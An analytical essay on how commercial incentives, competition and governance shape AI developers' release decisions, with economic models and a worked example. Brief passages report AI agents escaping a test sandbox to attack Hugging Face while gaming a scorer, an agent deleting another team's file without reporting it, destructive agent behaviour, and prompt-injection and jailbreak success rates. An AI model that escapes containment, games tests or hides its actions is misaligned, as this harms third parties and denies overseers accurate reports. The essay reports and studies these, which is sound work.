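# Commercial Incentives and Public Safety in the Release of AI Capabilities

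## What it means for a profitable release to put the public at risk

An AI developer trains general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, and decides when and how other people may use them. A release makes a capability of such a model available outside the company. It can bring the developer revenue and benefit its customers while exposing people who bought nothing to part of the risk. For example, a model that finds security holes in software is worth money to the software's owner and also to a thief. Economists have studied this pattern for about a century, starting with industries that pollute. For AI, the questions are how far a developer's own interest will lead it to hold back capabilities that would make the public worse off, and what lawsuits, disclosure duties or rules before release could do when that interest is not enough.

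### Who releases AI models, and in what form

Frontier developers are the few companies with the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). They sell subscriptions to a chat application and metered access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. They charge for metered access by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million tokens that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns.

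OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues and large costs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but it was still a long way from profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and it made its first operating profit during that period. But it has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimated it can recoup only if its annual revenue also reaches the hundreds of billions. Its customers can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on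 the hook for billions in compute*, treated this mismatch as central to the company's finances. A company with such large commitments and no guaranteed customers needs a steady supply of capabilities that people will pay for.

The narrowest kind of release goes to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them and says the purpose was defensive, to give organisations that maintain critical software a head start on attackers. Paid access is wider. Anyone with an account can use the model, but it stays on computers that the developer controls. A developer can offer both kinds of access to the same model. Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos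 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying system, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. A release decision therefore covers both a model and its restrictions, and two decisions about the same model can carry very different risks.

Open-weight release is the widest form of release. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models this way, as has OpenAI with some smaller ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes real advantages: researchers can inspect such a model, and people with little money can adapt it to a neglected language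 or a medical task. The report also stresses that users can remove the model's safeguards more easily and that the developer cannot recall it. A hosting site can take down its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model still has it.

A developer can quickly withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that service came back about two weeks later. But suspending a model does not undo what people have already done with it. It also does not protect against theft of the weights, because a stolen model, like a published one, cannot be recalled. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented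 theft of this kind, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Externality and the people who bear the risk

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it and is not reflected in their profit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. The factory pays for coal and labour but not for the harm its soot does to its neighbours, so the price of its goods is too low and it makes too many of them. Pigou also gave examples of benefits, such as knowledge that spreads from one firm to others free of charge.

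Some harms from an AI model are not externalities, because they fall on the user, who chose the product and can stop paying for it. This gives the developer a reason to care about them, but a weaker one than it first appears, because users cannot always tell what they are getting. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a customer comparing those scores would not have noticed the change.

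Other harm falls on identifiable people who never chose the product. If someone uses an image model to fabricate an intimate picture of a classmate, she suffers psychologically and socially. Bengio and colleagues use this case as their example of a market failure. She may have a claim against the person who made the picture, and possibly against the company, but she has no subscription to cancel and no say beforehand in how the company builds or sells its model.

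A release can also harm collective safety, the level of risk that everyone bears, including people who never use the product. Cheaper cyberattacks are the clearest example. Faivre and Cen count among their costs the direct losses from attacks, the legal bills, and the money that institutions then spend on insurance and stronger defences. Even a hospital that is never attacked pays for insurance and defences. A danger is a common hazard when any one developer can create it and it harms the public and all the other developers together. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the resulting incentive as "privatized profits but socialized harms", and observed that the staff of every AI company are exposed to recklessness at every other. This is one respondent's opinion, not a survey finding, but it fairly explains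 why working at an AI company doesn't protect people from these harms.

Bengio and colleagues explain why markets handle such harm badly. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when the damage is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, and much of the damage from AI is all three. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The law may not correct this, because a victim may be unable to link an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application or the user. Their claim is cautious (companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised"), and they do not estimate the size of the shortfall. Their explanation is general, so whether it applies to a particular release, and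 how strongly, still has to be established.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would bring the firm $2 billion in profit, and its users would gain $3 billion beyond what they pay. It would also cause $8 billion in expected harm to other people, of which the firm expects to pay $0.4 billion in settlements and damages.

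| In billions of dollars | What the firm counts | What society as a whole gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any payment for harm | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Benefit to users | 0 | +3.0 |
| Harm to others | −0.4 | −8.0 |
| Total | +1.6 | −3.0 |

The firm releases the model because it gains $1.6 billion, but society loses $3 billion. The right-hand column has no separate line for the $0.4 billion the firm pays the people it harmed, because that payment is only a transfer. Those people remain $7.6 billion worse off after receiving it.

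Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so $8 billion might mean steady losses of about that amount or a one-in-a-hundred chance of an $800 billion disaster. A company with only $40 billion could pay no more than that towards such a disaster, so its expected payment is one per cent of $40 billion, which is the $0.4 billion in the table. The two columns can therefore differ even where courts work perfectly.

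Two economic models of companies that deploy AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) include the same gap between a firm's losses and society's. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an agent may suffer a security breach with probability *p*, costing the firm *L*. The total expected damage to society is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders for each dollar the firm itself loses. With the invented figures, *e* is 19. A firm in this model may deploy less than it would in a world without breaches, because it fears its own losses, and still deploy more than is best for everyone. Evidence that a developer is holding something back therefore does not settle whether it is holding back enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) focuses on how much of the risk from unchecked agents the firm itself bears, through courts, insurers, disclosure rules or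 a damaged reputation. That share is five cents in the dollar in the table, and in the paper's model a firm's spending on checking its agents roughly follows the incentive this share creates.

The firm drops the release once it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm, or $2 billion. Making it pay for all the harm would also stop this release, but the same rule can block releases that benefit society. If the harm had been $4 billion, society would have gained $1 billion from the release, but a firm facing the whole bill would have lost $2 billion and refused, unless it could raise its prices and collect part of what its users gain. The users' $3 billion gain matters to the public but, like the harm, isn't part of the firm's own profit.

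This analysis assumes a company that considers only its own profits and losses, but some companies have committed to considering other interests too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. The opening pages of the filing do not specify how much weight each should get. In the example, a company that ignored its users' gains would refuse the release even if it counted each dollar of uncompensated harm to strangers as only 22 cents of its own loss.

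### Defects, deliberate wrongs and honest mistakes

The firm in the example sold a model that does exactly what its buyers want and leaves them $3 billion better off. A defective product does not do what its buyers want, so this model is not defective, and repairing it would not help the public.

Nor need the firm have done a deliberate wrong. It may wish nobody any harm, tell no lies and break no law. It has only added up the costs that fall on it. (A company that conceals what it knows in order to keep selling is a different matter, and a worse one, although the same incentive may have led it there.)

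An honest mistake about risk is harder to distinguish from a decision to put profit ahead of safety. If the developer had tested the model carefully and concluded in good faith that the expected harm was $500 million, better science would correct the error. But it would not change the behavior of the firm in the table, which already knows the figure is $8 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly distinguishes accidents, which happen despite good intentions, from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks because profits are at stake. Outsiders will often struggle to tell the two apart, and each can contribute to the other. For example, a firm that will pay for only a twentieth of a harm has little financial reason to find out how large the harm is.

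### Releases that make the public safer

A release can also benefit outsiders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 the first Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and health care. When the maintainer of a widely used program repairs a flaw, everyone who depends on that program is safer, and most of them have never paid Anthropic anything. This benefit is also an externality, and a developer that ignores it may release too little or too late. If the hypothetical release had also spared outsiders $4 billion in losses from attacks, society would have had a net gain of $1 billion.

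The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired. Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. A model that can find flaws for a system's owner can also find them for an intruder, which is why the company kept this one from the general public. It expected other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Bengio and colleagues regard the general balance between attack and defence as uncertain. It probably depends on who gets access first, how quickly patches reach the machines that need them, and how much the release adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. Faivre and Cen point out that before any misuse has occurred, it is hard to forecast which capabilities people will exploit, or who will do it, so a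 developer weighing a real release won't have a ready estimate like the $8 billion in the table.

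## When customers and investors reward safety, and when they do not

A developer with no close rival can test a model for as long as it likes without losing a customer, so any gap in its safety work comes from its own calculation of profit, not from pressure from competitors. It still has commercial reasons to be careful, because an unsafe model is often a bad product too.

### The commercial case for safety

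A business that gives an AI agent access to its files can lose money when the agent misbehaves. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. In 43% of them the agent was overeager, and in 17% it did something destructive. Most of the incidents did little harm, but about a fifth caused damage that was difficult or impossible to undo. Nobody has verified these complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories, so the percentages are rough. The complaints still show that customers notice and resent such failures. A developer can therefore attract customers by offering agents that fail less often, and much of the training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

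Reputation gives the developer a second reason to take safety seriously. A bank may have to justify its choice of AI supplier to its customers and regulators, which is harder if the supplier has been involved in a scandal. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models once answered almost any question, including dangerous ones, but have since become much more cautious. She was less sure that this caution would last if competition grew stronger.

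The argument works for safety that buyers can see and that protects them. The bank wants an agent that won't leak its records. It gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a chemical weapon, and may find the safeguard a nuisance if it blocks an innocent question. Hidden faults are a problem even when the buyer is at risk. Only 15 of the 3,607 complaints concern hidden backdoors, but people complain about what they notice, so the low number is weak evidence of how common such faults are.

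*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, but its revenue still grew rapidly that quarter. Its customers had little reason of their own to leave, since the attack hit another company. OpenAI might have earned even more without the scandal, so its growth doesn't prove that customers ignored it.

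### A model of one provider and its clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how strongly the customers' interest in safety reaches the developer. The model has one provider of a language model and several client firms that compete with each other. They might be travel agencies that use it to run their customer-service chatbots. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but now and then it gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays for that in fines or lost reputation. The provider pays nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

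1. The provider decides how much safety training to do. This benefits every client.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to pay for, which benefits that client alone.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one. The formulas allow for different rates of learning, but in a simple case a client's cost for each unit it sells is

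*c* = *a* + *b*/*s*, where *s* = *k* + √*n*.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider has used and *k* is the amount the client has added. The square root is there because the provider's general data suit a client's task less well than the client's own. *b* is the part of accident costs that more safety data can remove, and *a* is every other cost. A client keeps adding data until the next item costs more than it saves, which happens at *s* = √(*bA*/*λ*), where *λ* is the price of an item of data and *A* measures how much the client's profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already reached that level, the client adds nothing.

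Competition between clients makes *A* larger than it would be if they acted together. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole does not, because rivals lose them. Clients therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five clients whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, each client's target is 53% above that level according to the formulas.

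The clients invest "too much" only from the industry's point of view. On the same figures, they invest about 3% less than would maximise the sum of the industry's profit and consumers' gains from trade, and that sum excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding more clients does not always help, because it reduces everyone's profits and so leaves each client with less to gain from an improvement.

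The provider is in a weaker position. It has a reason to invest because clients will pay more for a safer model, but it has already spent the money when bargaining starts, and it must then split the gain with them. Suppose clients pay a flat subscription and the provider gets half of what each client gains. In the simple case above, as long as the clients are also investing, the provider uses a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The clients as a group would be better off if they paid it to do more, but no single client's bargain provides for that.

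Total safety does not necessarily fall when the provider invests too little. Where clients are also investing, they make up the whole shortfall, but money is wasted because each client pays separately for work the provider could have done once. Total safety is too low when the best plan for the industry would have the provider do more than the clients would ever do for themselves.

Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors, such as toxic remarks and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The formula for a client's target suggests that the result would carry over badly to harms that fall on outsiders, because *b* includes only costs that come back to the client. A client that pays for a twentieth of the harm, as in the previous section's worked example, aims for only 22% of the safety data it would want if it paid for all of it. If the client pays for none of the harm, *b* is zero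 and it adds no safety data. It also won't pay the provider a higher fee to prevent that harm, so the provider loses its reason to invest as well.

Tsoy's model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, which is plausible for training that prevents bad legal advice but less so for a safeguard that sometimes refuses legitimate requests. The main version assumes the provider is not liable for accidents. In an extension, Tsoy divides the existing liability between provider and clients and finds that safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability can raise investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

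Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. Fees fall because clients can choose another provider, but safety investment stays the same. The order of release has no effect in this version, so a provider cannot lose business by spending longer on safety.

### Whether buyers can compare safety

Tsoy's clients know what accidents will cost them. Real buyers have had to rely mostly on safety figures that developers publish about their own models. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan opened a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 tests, one of which measures reward hacking, meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to Faisal, this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file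 that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The differences between models were large:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

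A buyer can learn something from the gap between 4% and 50%. Smaller gaps are less informative because the margins of error are wide, with Opus 5.5's ranging from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also changes with the type of failure. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases when they could try 15 different attacks.

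Cheating is also hard to measure. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had a language model review all of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. An agent that hides its cheating well gets a better score than it deserves on tests that rely on such a reviewer. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest. It pays for the public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

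Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that he hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. In early December 2026 the tracker was days old, too new to have shown any effect on sales. Later sales figures will be hard to interpret, because some of the models that cheat least are also among the most capable, and customers may be buying them for their ability. A fair test would need to compare sales of two models that are similar in ability and price but differ in how often they cheat.

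Earlier evidence is indirect. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, including Opus 5. Opus 5 cheats more than three times as often as Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, so some of the dislike may have been a reaction to unreliable behaviour. But Mowshowitz does not say why people disliked Opus 5, and they may have just found it less capable.

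Publishing a score also doesn't make buyers care about it. Gray Swan tests how well models' safeguards resist people seeking help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The difference could matter a great deal to the public, but a company choosing an agent to write its software has little reason to pay more for the lower rate.

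### Investors, charters and trustees

If customers will not pay for this kind of safety, the people who control the developer could still insist on it. In an ordinary company the directors answer to stockholders. Stockholders have some reason to fear a disaster, since it could make their shares worthless, but they can't lose more than they invested, however much harm the company does to others.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so the directors of both must consider more than their stockholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference to the Associated Press. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept Musk's offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation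 could have weighed their doubts against the price. But the experts in the ABC News report also stress how much leeway the company has in judging whether it is benefiting society. Under such a charter, a director may give up profit for safety, but may also decide that selling the product benefits the public. Kreps expects the test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent, because the listed companies of this type, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

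Anthropic has added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees began with one of five board seats and would eventually fill three. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, was joining trustees with backgrounds in global health, national security and law.

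Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trustees are there for extreme events and that the company does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. They can, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board, so if they opposed a particular release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

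OpenAI has a more direct check. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint every director, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether these structures can override profit

The case for Anthropic's arrangement is that it keeps control away from people who mainly want a return. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but the buyers did not get control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the trust can elect a majority of the board, and a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and other general matters. Outside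 investors therefore could not vote the leadership out for delaying a profitable model.

Critics doubt that the trust could stop a release that the founders wanted. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company published these details, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust or abolish it. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing partly supports this objection, since the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. For now, then, the value of the protection against outside investors depends on how the founders use it.

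Investors also have influence without votes, because Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed the $131 billion it had in hand before the listing. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. Whoever controls the board, a long delay to a valuable model would reduce its sales and could deter new investors.

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. The episode is only partial evidence of what would happen if directors tried to block a particular product, because the dispute was not about one. Fried, whose paper on such corporate guardians was covered in Fortune, argues that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained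 now than they were in 2023. Altman selected the company's current board, and nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on it, so the people who can veto a release are largely the same people who are responsible for the company's business. Fried also thinks that such guardians have harmed both investors and the missions they were supposed to protect.

In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had refused to remove safety protections that the US Department of War wanted gone, although this put government business at risk. The refusal is good evidence that a developer's leaders will sometimes accept a loss on principle, but it does not show whether Anthropic's trustees could have forced the same decision on leaders who wanted the money. There appears to be no public record of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopping a profitable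 release against management's wishes, though either body may have done so privately or influenced a decision before it led to a confrontation.

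## How competition between developers makes caution costly

A developer that delays can lose far more than a few customers if the first company to reach a new capability keeps most of the market. Tsoy's model omits this possibility, but it is central to race models. These models date back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

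A developer can race, developing as fast as possible, or pace, holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. Most race models are about the speed of development rather than the release of a finished product, but a developer that slows its research or delays a release gives up the chance to reach the market before its rivals in either case.

### What a developer gains and risks by arriving a month earlier

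*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

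The developers share the danger, because if any of them loses control of a model, all of them lose everything they stood to gain. Some of the danger builds up each month a powerful model is in use, and some comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spends more months exposed at that level, so delay reduces risk only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's calibration, if safety knowledge did not grow at all, neither racing developers nor a common rule (a limit that binds every developer at once) would slow development.

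Let *V* be the value of a month, roughly the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises if all the developers take one month longer. Suppose one of *N* developers speeds up and arrives a month earlier:

1. It adds *V*/*N* to the hazard, because it accounts for one *N*th of the industry's danger. Every developer bears this increase, so together they lose *V*, but the one that sped up counts only its own loss of *V*/*N*.
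2. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its money sooner.
3. It also gains *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from better odds of winning the commercial prize. Here *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn, and *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early.

A racing developer goes faster until the loss in the first step equals the gains in the other two, which happens when

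*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule moves all the developers' arrival dates together. One of them still wins the prize, so arriving sooner gives the industry only earlier income, and the best rule for the developers as a group ends the delay at *V* = *r*. Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half of the total and a *κ* of 0.075, which means that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. With these figures, another month of delay is worthwhile under a common rule if it improves the chance of survival by at least 0.25%, while a racing developer requires 8.3%, 33 times as much.

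### How much of the race comes from the prize

The formula separates two reasons for going faster than a common rule would allow. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, meaning that each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan calculated what would happen without each of them:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
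|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, capability research almost stops, but it still reaches the end of the takeoff in under six years. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot.

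A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily as it otherwise would, including the gain from better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

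The 75% in the first row is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would pick that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for developers to race this hard, and how far they would then slow down under a common rule. It can't show that real developers do race this hard. Fitting *κ* this way also makes the contest likely to look important, because the calculation attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the hazard externality don't explain.

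If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is lowered to 25%, the hazard externality becomes a larger cause of the gap than the contest. The contest then explains 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second, an average of 44%. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits, because impatience and the externality are already enough to push developers past the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, though these figures do not assume a rapid takeoff and so should be lower than estimates that do. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions. However, they counted a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than Gan's.

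The 69-month figure also depends on whose interests the rule serves. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' expected earnings. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour a slower pace if delay still reduces the risk.

### More developers, one cautious developer and shared findings

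With two developers in this model, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, developers put everything except the fixed safety share into capability research, and the probability reaches 81%. As the number of developers grows, each takes into account a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals whose customers it could win. These figures assume that the industry is equally dangerous at a given speed however many companies it contains. If each new developer adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

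Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work), and safety, which makes disaster less likely. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In some versions of the model, mergers can therefore make the public better off.

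One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. If all three promised to keep to the lower speed, the promise would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so it leaves this incentive in place.

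Racing between developers also offsets part of the benefit of safety research. If this research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then matter less, so developers would speed up and the probability would fall only to 66%. Requiring all of them to spend 25% of their computing power on safety would reduce it to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

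Gan's most surprising result is that the industry would slow to the coordinated pace if every developer immediately published its capability findings. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also speed up the whole industry, bringing forward everyone's income and everyone's danger in the same proportion. A developer deciding how much to contribute would therefore weigh the two as someone setting a common rule for the industry would.

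Real publication falls short of this ideal. A delay of a few months before publishing restores part of the contest, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result is also about sharing findings between developers, and Gan interprets the danger as loss of control over misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. So the result offers little reassurance about publishing a model's weights, where much of the concern is misuse.

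### When two firms can hold each other back

Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down. Yet each firm's reply to the other may be what makes restraint possible. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention. Their model has four parts:

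- **Capability.** Each firm's capability, *A*, rises at a speed that the firm can change at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier.
- **Safety threshold.** This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- **Hazard.** This is the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and positive above it, and it may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
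- **Payoff.** At each moment firm *i* earns exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ). Its own capability raises its profit at rate *α* and its rival's lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. The firm adds up these profits, discounting later ones at rate *r* and weighting them by the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety threshold, each earning a profit of 1. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, face no hazard and see profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*). A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so joint pacing is worth

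*P* = 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)].

If they race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the firms face a hazard *λ*, which reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. Joint racing is worth

*R* = 1/[*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)].

When the hazard changes as the race goes on, *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Pacing pays at least as well as racing when the denominator of *P* is no larger than that of *R*. After *r* cancels, this leaves

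*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05. If time is measured in years, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when the firms race and by 5% when they pace. The firms are better off pacing once racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year, because the hazard then cancels out the extra growth.

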